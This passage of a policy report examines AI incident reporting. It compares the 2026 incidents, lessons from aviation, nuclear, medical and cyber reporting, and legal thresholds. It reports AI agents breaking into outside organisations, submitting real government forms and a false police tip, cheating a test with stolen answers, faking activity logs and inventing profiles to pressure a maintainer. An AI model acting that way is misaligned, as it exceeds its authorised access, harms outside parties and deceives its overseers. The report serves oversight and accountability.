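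The false police tip dates from 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form as if it might have relevant information. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

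Anthropic detected the tip in late September. It notified the police on 7 October and told them it would publish a report that Friday, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Hoefer writes that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Anthropic actually notified them 81 days after the tip.

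### The dates compared

The table lists the incidents in the order the public learned of them. All dates are in 2026, and a dash means that the accounts cited above do not establish the date.

| Incident | Occurred | Detected | Notice to victim or authority | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 19–20 July (OpenAI) | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
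| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July; one victim later | 30 July |
| Models act against real targets in UK AISI's test | July | — | — | 4 August |
| Meta's unreleased model hacks a real system | — | — | — | 6 August |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German website | May | — | — | September (Reuters) |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a fourth organisation | January | August | By September | September |
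| Anthropic's model submits visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic's model sends a false police tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October |

### Who found the incidents

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have noticed the incident by itself. It had a security team and automated detection, and the attack was very large, with more than 17,000 recorded events. A smaller company with a weak password might never have noticed the break-in, let alone learned that the intruder was an AI model under test.

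Even when a victim's or bystander's defences worked, the developer did not necessarily hear about it. The software library's security system removed the malicious package after an hour, but Anthropic learned of it only from its July review. The police website's spam filter caught the false tip, and nobody traced it to an AI company. If a website operator suspected that an AI agent had sent such a form, it would have to work out which of several developers to ask. A public contact point for victims at each frontier developer would help, and it could also send a copy of each complaint to CAISI or UK AISI.

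Anthropic found all four incidents it disclosed, but its later searches appear to have worked better than its routine monitoring. It began the first search in response to OpenAI's publication, and Casar (2026) wrote to the company that nothing in its answers suggested that its own systems "would ever have caught these incidents". Casar was pressing Anthropic for documents and had reason to put the point strongly, but the dates support him, since the January break-in had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

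The later searches had limits too. Anthropic had finished its review of 481 million transcripts by September but discovered the visa applications and the police tip only late that month. The review had looked for cases as serious as the four break-ins, so a clean result did not rule out other incidents.

### How long detection and notice took

Most of the delay came before anyone detected the incidents. Anthropic took about three months to detect the earliest incident it disclosed in July and at least six months to detect the January break-in. It took about four months to find the first visa application and about ten weeks to find the police tip. Once it knew about the three break-ins, it contacted the victims within three days. It took at least a week to make contact about the visa applications and the police tip, although it did not have to track down an unknown victim in those cases.

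A reporting deadline that starts at detection would have shortened only this last, smaller part of the delay. If a law had given Anthropic 72 hours after it found the police tip, the police would have heard in late September or the first days of October instead of on 7 October, still more than two months after the tip. To eliminate the other ten weeks of delay, the law would also have had to make the company check what its models were doing on real websites.

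The length of OpenAI's delay depends on what counts as detection. The alert on 19 July came eight days after the break-in began, and OpenAI told Hugging Face the next day. But an internal team had seen agents on the internet around 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI told Hugging Face. If a deadline had started with the 27 June alert, a report could have been due before agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July. If it had started only when staff understood what had happened, nothing would have been due until 20 July. Hoefer uses the police tip to argue that an incident has at least three different clocks, and OpenAI's case suggests that the moment of detection is the hardest to define in writing.

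OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Its on-call staff investigated the June alert and linked it to a known test. Because they expected hacking in a hacking test, it was easy to treat a real warning as part of the exercise. This problem would probably arise at any developer that runs such tests. A rule that staff must report every case of unauthorised internet access by an agent to a senior manager would leave less to the judgement of whoever is on call.

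### When the tester or a contractor is involved

Outside testers were involved in at least five of the incidents. All four of Anthropic's break-ins occurred in tests built by the same partner, and the fifth incident occurred in UK AISI's own evaluation. Anthropic says a misunderstanding between it and the partner left the test machines connected to the internet. Neither company noticed until Anthropic's review in July.

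In such cases nobody may feel responsible for watching the logs. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July, whether the companies had collected network logs, and who had the job of reviewing them. According to his letter of 2 September, Anthropic's reply did not address these questions. Anthropic has since set requirements for outside partners to meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

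A testing agreement between a government and a developer binds only those two parties. If xAI hired a contractor and the contractor's staff saw xAI's model break into another company, they would have no duty under the agreement to tell CAISI, and their contract with xAI might forbid it. The agreement could make xAI require every testing contractor, by contract, to report such incidents to it immediately. xAI's own deadline would then start when the contractor found out, so a company could not gain time by outsourcing its riskiest tests.

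The other incidents show that trouble can also arise without outside testers. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from OpenAI's own research environment. The police tip came from Haiku, not from a frontier model that had just learned to hack, and Haiku was performing ordinary tasks on ordinary web pages. A clause limited to cyber security evaluations of frontier models would not have covered the tip.

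### What prompted the disclosures

No developer in these cases is known to have gone public because a law on AI incidents required it. A California official told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for a report under the state's frontier AI law. In October, the White House demanded immediate disclosure in response to Anthropic's visa applications, so the demand cannot have caused Anthropic to report them. A company could have filed a confidential report with a regulator, for example under the European Union's rules. OpenAI's July statement and updates mention no notice to a government, but the company may still have sent one.

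Some of the disclosures were less voluntary than they appear. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face's investigation had already turned up the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers, and it might well have identified OpenAI anyway. Reuters was the first to publish news of the incident involving the German website. Anthropic's disclosure in July is the best evidence that a company will sometimes report a serious incident that no victim has noticed, although OpenAI's announcement had made disclosure easier and silence riskier.

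A developer that discloses voluntarily also decides what to disclose and when. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police two days before it published, which gave them little time to search their records and respond. According to Fortune, it briefed the White House on the cases involving federal, state and local agencies, and notified each agency. Private companies and ordinary people had no comparable channel and depended on the developer to find them.

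### Incidents missing from the record

The table lists incidents that somebody found and disclosed, and nobody outside the companies knows what share of the total these represent. Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, and whether the company had told anyone about them. He wrote in September that Anthropic had not answered. The same questions would be worth asking every frontier developer, including those that have disclosed no incidents.

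The table also omits some disclosed events. Fortune notes that in September OpenAI published six reports of model behaviour it called "unexpected or concerning". The AI Incident Database lists another case from that month, in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted images from ChatGPT users to outside websites in 53 instances. This could count as one incident or 53, depending on the method. Anthropic treated four attacks on the same company as one incident, while UK AISI counted individual actions within one evaluation to reach its figure of 19.

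For the same reasons, readers can't use the table to rank the companies by safety. Anthropic appears most often, but it also searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found. Google DeepMind and xAI do not appear. They may have had no comparable incidents, searched less thoroughly, or kept the results to themselves. A ranking based on public disclosures would reward companies for searching less or withholding results.

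The delays are probably underestimates too, because the table includes only incidents that someone has detected. If a model broke into a company in May 2026 and nobody had noticed by early December, the detection delay would already be at least six months, longer than in almost every case in the table.

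## How aviation, nuclear power, medicine and cyber security report incidents

The developers in the 2026 cases mostly decided whom to tell and when. US airlines, nuclear plants and medical device makers must follow federal rules on which events to report and how quickly. Some of these reporting systems are about 50 years old, so researchers have had time to measure what they catch and miss. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes their purpose as pooling information that can warn users, inform later regulation and improve practice.

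### Aviation: a compulsory notice and a confidential one

US aviation has a compulsory reporting system for serious accidents and a voluntary one for almost everything else. The compulsory rule, eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, requires the aircraft's operator to notify the nearest National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) office "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available". The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines.

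The duty covers any accident that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. It also covers listed events even when nobody is hurt, such as a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays, or an airliner landing on a taxiway. The definitions are specific. An injury is serious if, for example, it puts someone in hospital for more than 48 hours, and a dented engine cowling does not count as substantial damage.

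The first notice is brief and covers the aircraft, the operator, the pilot, the time and place, the number of dead and injured, and whatever the operator knows about the cause and damage. The operator must file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but for the listed incidents only if the NTSB asks for one. In the meantime, it must preserve the wreckage, the flight recordings and all internal documents about the event. Notice is also required if an aircraft is overdue and the operator believes there has been an accident, even if no one has found the wreck.

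The voluntary system grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, after the crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

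The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA runs it with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and pilots. The FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the system, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, the association of American private pilots.

Anyone in aviation, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, can file a report with NASA. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says that two analysts screen each report within five working days, and that an analyst may phone the reporter for details. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter, returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original. If the report describes a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix it, but can't order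 anyone to do so.

Pilots also get limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years and have filed the report within 10 days. This gives pilots a reason to report mistakes that nobody else has noticed.

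The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million reports, and NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts based on them, or about one for every 280 reports. Some alerts led to small fixes that are easy to trace. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather and move it closer to the runway edge. After another alert, the FAA arranged to correct a navigation chart.

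NASA also says the reports contributed considerably to the Sterile Cockpit Rule of 1981, which bars airline crews from non-essential tasks and conversation during critical phases of flight. NASA is describing its own programme, but it concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Better engines, training and navigation also made flying safer, so reporting alone can't explain the fall in accidents. The number of reports doesn't measure danger either, as it fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

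### Nuclear power: a deadline that depends on severity

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, sets shorter deadlines for worse events. Under its rule 10 CFR 50.72, as it stood in 2025, a plant that declares an emergency must notify the NRC's operations centre within an hour. It has four hours to report events such as a shutdown required by its operating limits, and eight hours to report others, such as the discovery that a safety barrier is seriously degraded. The plant must then submit a written report on causes and corrective actions within 60 days. President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the commission's rules in May 2025, so these deadlines may have changed.

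One of the NRC's triggers for a four-hour report would be useful in AI. A plant must notify the NRC within four hours if it plans a news release about a safety event or tells another government agency about one, so the regulator shouldn't learn of the event from a newspaper. If frontier developers had a similar duty to CAISI, Anthropic would have had to notify CAISI within hours of calling the Philadelphia police about the false tip.

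The company files these reports under its own name, and the NRC publishes most of them. The NRC keeps inspectors at each operating plant, who can compare the reports with what they saw. Because the company can't report anonymously, the system depends on its duty to report, its licence and the inspectors.

### Medicine: firms must report, clinicians may

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires reports from companies and invites them from doctors, nurses and patients. A medical device maker must report within 30 days of learning that a product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The deadline is five working days if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Drug companies have 15 days to report a serious side effect that the product's label doesn't list.

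Device makers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody but would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again. This makes it compulsory to report some near misses, whereas in most industries reporting them is voluntary. Under the FDA's rule, a report is not an admission that the product was at fault. Patients can still sue, but a company can report a suspicion without conceding the case.

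Hospitals must report deaths linked to medical devices, but individual clinicians generally report voluntarily. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that mandatory reports from manufacturers make up 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's central system. Voluntary reports can still matter, because a doctor may be the first to suspect that a patient's new symptom comes from a drug. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

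### Cyber security: a working law and an unfinished one

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 covers important organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. An organisation with a significant incident must send a national response team or authority an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, an initial assessment within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that assessment. Notification does not by itself increase the organisation's liability. Unusually, the directive also sets a deadline for the recipient, which should reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible and include advice if the organisation asks for it.

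The United States passed its own law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), in March 2022, but companies still don't have to report under it. The law left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and that the White House was still reviewing the rule on 10 November 2026. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. Many commenters on the draft had asked for a narrower scope and closer alignment with other federal rules.

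Once the rule takes effect, operators of critical infrastructure will have to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Fisher Phillips' *New Federal Cybersecurity Reporting Rules are on Their Way* says the draft also required supplementary reports as new facts emerged. Under the proposal, CISA could subpoena a company it suspected of failing to report, and companies would have to keep the relevant records for two years, according to Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA)* says the reports will help it send assistance, spot trends and warn other potential victims. The law requires CISA to make a report available within 24 hours to other federal agencies that need it.

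A company may have to report the same attack many times. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, quotes the government's count of 22 federal agencies with cyber reporting requirements, only three of which accept another agency's form. He argues that harmonisation will fail until governments work out which decisions each report should inform, because those decisions should determine the deadline and the questions. An agency warning other victims needs a few facts within hours, while one revising a safety standard can wait months for a proper analysis.

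The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a practical example for AI incident reporting. Companies report oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea to the center, and its staff pass the reports to the right agencies. Without a similar center for AI, a developer whose model had broken into a hospital's computers might have to work out during the emergency which of several federal and state offices to call first.

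### Automated driving: a trigger that ignores blame

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports from makers and operators of automated vehicles since 2021. Its order covers driverless cars and cars whose software steers and brakes under a driver's supervision. The company must report a serious crash if the automation was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so it can't delay the report while it investigates whether the software caused the crash, which could take months. In June 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for a first report from one day to five.

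On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time but left out the most important fact, that the taxi had dragged her. It later agreed to pay the regulator a $1.5 million penalty and admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report. A reporting deadline therefore needs to come with some independent way of checking the report's contents.

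NHTSA's crash counts also depend on how manufacturers learn about crashes. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, while other manufacturers rely on owners to complain, so a company with better data can appear to have more dangerous cars. Dixon and Frase note that reported crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot increased significantly between 2019 and 2023, to more than 736. But the reporting order took effect halfway through that period, so some of the increase probably reflects better reporting.

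### Incidents that nobody reports and reports that nobody acts on

To measure under-reporting, researchers count the same events in an independent source, such as patients' medical records, and compare the totals. In medicine, a 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir of 37 studies of drug side effects found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed patients in Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. Staff often didn't realise they should report these events.

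Reporting can be much more complete in aviation than in medicine. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, mostly through one central system, though at least ten others contribute. A bird strike often leaves a dent or feathers that a mechanic can find later, while a drug's side effect can look like the illness the drug was meant to treat. An AI agent that breaks into a computer system may leave equally clear traces in its developer's logs, but the developer has to keep and search those logs to find them.

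Fear of legal consequences also discourages people from reporting incidents. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if courts could not obtain them. Companies also take advantage of unclear rules. When some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, companies did not report thefts in which the attacker had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

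A related study found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies improved their security to avoid having to report. This is some of the better evidence that mandatory reporting can reduce harm as well as record it, although complaints are an imperfect measure of identity theft.

Even a well-designed voluntary system run by an independent body can fail to attract participants. The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS for the railways and had NASA run that system too. NASA mentions the railway system as a sign of ASRS's influence, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies had joined by 2022, according to figures that Wei and Heim cite. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

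The failures are most frustrating when the right people had the information. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling water. Early in 1978, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor, urged the firm to send clearer instructions to its other customers. The firm had not done so by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake and part of the reactor's core melted. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, documented the missed warning.

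Something similar happened in aviation on 29 January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found 15,214 occasions in existing records from October 2021 to December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the airport. In 85 of these, the two aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. American aviation has some of the most admired reporting systems in any industry, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route despite having data on these encounters.

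### The features that recur

Wei and Heim studied nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cyber security, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They describe each reporting system along seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Options | Usual pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from incidents, or holding someone accountable | One goal per system |
| Who reports and who receives | Companies, employees, users, victims, outsiders; regulators or other bodies | Regulators usually receive compulsory reports; other bodies often run learning systems |
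| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Most safety systems don't accept reports about rights |
| How far the risk has gone | Hazards, hazardous situations, near misses or actual harm | Mandates mainly cover severe harm; near misses are usually voluntary |
| Enforcement | Compulsory or voluntary | Penalties for silence in compulsory systems; limited protection in voluntary ones |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Companies' compulsory reports are open or confidential |
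| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Regulators can penalise; other bodies mostly share lessons |

Most of these industries use several systems because no single reporter sees everything. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation employees. Victims also tend to complain to the business they deal with directly. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. The owner of a website damaged by an AI agent might likewise complain only to the web host.

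The industries also require reports of a narrow set of incidents and accept voluntary reports of a wider range. One estimate from health care puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. If that ratio held in AI, Anthropic's four disclosed break-ins would imply as many as 1,200 near misses. The ratio may be far off for AI, but it suggests why an agency should hire analysts before it asks for near-miss reports.

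### How far the analogy with AI holds

Arguments for copying these regimes usually start from the size of the danger. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research because the worst accidents in each could kill thousands of people within months. He treats their incident regimes as templates and proposes that AI companies notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. A similar worst case shows that a regime is worth having, but whether a borrowed procedure would work depends on who the operators are, what can go wrong and who investigates.

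Ortega's proposal also covers only publicly released systems, although he notes that the approach could extend to internal use. As written, it would not cover xAI's hypothetical break-in. Most airline accidents happen after the aircraft enters service, but several of the 2026 AI incidents occurred during testing, so a developer's duty to report has to begin earlier than the aviation analogy suggests.

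The most important difference between AI and aviation or nuclear power is licensing. An airline needs a certificate to fly passengers and a nuclear plant needs a licence to run, but an American company can train a frontier model without either. The protection in ASRS also depends on licensing, since the FAA can offer to waive a suspension only because it has the power to impose one. CAISI has no penalty to waive and can't stop a victim from suing, so candid reporting in AI would need a different incentive.

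AI also lacks agreed categories of failure. Aviation rules can list engine fires and runway mistakes because the industry agrees on what they are. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists the proper scope of mandatory reporting as an unsolved question. NHTSA's order offers a way around this problem by requiring companies to report crashes that happen with the automation running, even if they don't know the cause. An AI rule could similarly require a report whenever an agent entered a computer system without the system owner's permission, whether the agent misunderstood its instructions, ignored them or was running in a faulty test environment.

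AI has no equivalent of the NTSB either. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that unless a separate body investigates, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. Dixon and Frase also recommend an independent investigation agency for AI. But developers could start preserving evidence before one exists, as airlines must preserve wreckage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says an investigator would need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. Anthropic found its January break-in seven months later because the transcripts still existed. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would probably have lost those transcripts.

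Aviation's confidentiality is harder to copy in AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers, while NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands. If CAISI circulated an anonymous warning that a developer's unreleased model had attacked a model-sharing platform, competitors could probably guess which company it was. Confidential reporting might work better for individual engineers at a large company, since an outside body could hide their names from their employer. However, Wei and Heim point out that some of aviation's other voluntary programmes rely on labour unions, which hardly exist in AI.

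They also doubt that AI developers would cooperate as willingly as airlines, because competition is intense and developers already resist sharing technical details. General-purpose models can cause harm in any industry, so the relevant facts may be spread among hospitals, banks and software firms that have never dealt with an AI regulator. Close relations between the FAA and the airlines helped voluntary reporting, but similar relations in AI could let a few large companies shape the rules in their own favour.

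Copying an industry's reporting rules without its liability rules carries a risk. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers have studied nuclear liability law, which often directs claims to the plant operator, limits the amount and requires insurance. When a nuclear operator files a report, it therefore knows roughly who would pay for an accident and how much. An AI developer under the same reporting deadline would not, so its lawyers would have more reason to argue over the wording of the first notice.

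A short first notice followed by a fuller report is the easiest feature to transfer, because it doesn't depend on licences or settled categories. Aviation, nuclear power and European cyber security all use it, though they have little else in common. The wording of the deadline matters as much as its length. A deadline that starts when a company "reasonably believes" an incident has occurred might not have started for OpenAI on 27 June, when its staff misread an alert as part of a normal test. The 10-day limit for pilots in ASRS starts when they become aware of the violation or "should have been aware" of it. Under that wording, the start of OpenAI's deadline would depend on whether competent staff would have read the alert correctly.

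The organisation that receives reports needs deadlines too. Three Mile Island and the Washington collision both followed warnings that reached an organisation able to act on them. An AI agency could be required to acknowledge each serious report within a day, decide within a few days whether to warn other developers or potential victims, and publish how many reports it closed without action. These duties would not burden developers, but the agency would need enough technical staff to meet them.

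## Deciding what must be reported, to whom and how fast

The reporting threshold determines which events an AI agency hears about. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written thresholds into law, and three US federal agencies published another in voluntary guidance in October 2026. The Hugging Face breach easily meets the federal threshold and probably meets the European one, but California officials say it did not meet theirs.

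### What counts as an incident

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws, and Illinois's SB 315, require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. An event qualifies if it falls into any of four categories:

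- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

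These laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

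Only the deception category applies before anyone has suffered harm. If thieves copied the weights of xAI's best model, xAI would not have to report the theft unless it led to an injury or a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI object that a law limited to mass casualties and huge losses gives officials little information they wouldn't get anyway. They want the law to require reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm has followed.

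The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report these incidents to the EU AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't say how much property damage counts as serious, but far less than $1 billion can qualify.

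The Act's definition does not mention cyber attacks. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, does set a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach". This includes cyber attacks and a model copying its own weights to another computer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting rules, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that hasn't signed could argue that a break-in without serious damage isn't a serious incident.

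NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an incident by what an agent did, whether or not it caused harm. In a control incident, an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator set on the task, or the operator's means of overseeing it. This can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A control near miss falls short of this but creates an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident.

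The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into a company's computer systems causes both, while an agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident.

The definition leaves out some attacks on the agent. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed, so they would not classify it primarily as a control incident. A drafter who wants such attacks reported needs a separate trigger for them. Hoefer notes that the White House task force, which is designing its own reporting process, is looking at hacks and jailbreaks as well as models that cross boundaries on their own.

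The weakest word in the federal definition is "significant". The agencies list severity scores as future work and meanwhile ask each organisation to set its own criteria. This is reasonable in voluntary guidance, but in a legal duty it would let a company decide which of its own incidents were reportable. More changes are likely, because NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of its general guidelines on cyber incident response among its next tasks. A law or agreement that borrows the federal definition should copy the wording or name the version.

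### The Hugging Face breach under the state definition

OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so only the deception category could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena split that category into three conditions and doubted that the breach met all three.

One condition is deception against the developer. The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating the developer. But they may have just been using every available means to solve the task, and in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Stronger evidence of deception came in late August, when an independent report found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. A faked log misleads the people monitoring an agent, whether or not the agent has anything like an intention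 to deceive.

The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The breach took place during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure how well the models could hack assigned targets in a closed environment, not whether they would deceive their developer or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena therefore consider this condition arguably met. If the exemption covered every evaluation, most of the incidents of 2026 could never qualify.

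The hardest condition to satisfy is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider the breach, which caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of the mass casualties or losses in the statute. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also judged the impact limited but warned that the next incident could do more harm. California could argue that the condition concerns what an incident demonstrates, not what it causes. Agents that coordinate in secret, falsify logs and break into a company without human help have shown several abilities that a much worse attack would need. OpenAI could reply that almost every improvement in a model increases the risk a little, so "materially" must exclude small increases.

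OpenAI had to report the breach only if all the conditions held, so doubt about any one of them lowers the chance that it had to. Suppose a lawyer gave the deception condition an 80% chance of holding, the evaluation condition 80% and the risk condition 40%. If the three were independent, the chance that OpenAI had to report the breach would be about 26%.

Arnold and Llerena also object that the law requires answers too early. Officials often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or what an incident implies about future disasters, until someone has investigated, and incident reports are supposed to supply the facts for that investigation.

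Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to cover every cyber security incident that involves an AI company. That is a good reason to exclude a phishing attack on an AI company's payroll department, but a poor reason to exclude this breach, because the AI company's models carried out the attack.

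Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, and before the finding about the falsified logs became public. The office may therefore have judged the deception condition on weaker evidence than is now available. A law could deal with this by requiring developers to reconsider whether an incident is reportable whenever they learn something important about it.

### The other incidents of 2026

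The table applies the three definitions to the main incidents of 2026, including an early warning sign at OpenAI. "Doubtful" means the answer depends on an undefined word or unpublished facts. The answers are readings of the definitions, not official decisions, except for California's view of the Hugging Face breach.

| Incident | State laws: critical safety incident | EU Act and Code: serious incident or cyber breach | Federal guidance: control incident |
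|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent attacks an internal service, 8 May | Probably not | Probably not: no known outside harm | Probably |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Doubtful; California says no | Probably | Yes |
| Anthropic's models break into four organisations | No | Doubtful: "serious" is undefined | Probably |
| Models act against real targets in UK AISI's test | Probably not: the known deception targeted an outsider | Doubtful: no known serious harm | Probably |
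| Meta's unreleased model hacks a real system | No | Doubtful: Meta has not signed the Code | Probably |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German website | No | Doubtful: "serious" is undefined | Probably |
| Anthropic's model submits visa applications | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Anthropic's model sends a false police tip | No | Probably not | Doubtful: its instructions were very broad |

Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models or the takeover of the German website either. The law's deception category is narrow and only counts deception against the model's developer. It therefore excludes the UK AISI case, in which an agent invented online profiles to pressure the maintainer of a software project.

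OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. By contrast, the company apparently did not have to report the breach to its home state, California. The EU notification does not prove that the breach met the legal definition, since a cautious company may report an event it believes is exempt.

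The federal definition is most useful for the visa applications. Anthropic had told the model to work on a practice form, but it submitted the real one, which Hoefer thinks looks a lot like a control incident. A conventional cyber security rule would probably not have required a report, because the model hacked nothing.

The police tip is harder to classify. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent its own tasks, so the model was arguably following instructions when it filled in the form, even though nobody wanted that result. Haiku may also be too small to be covered by the state laws, which define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California encourages reports about smaller models but doesn't require them.

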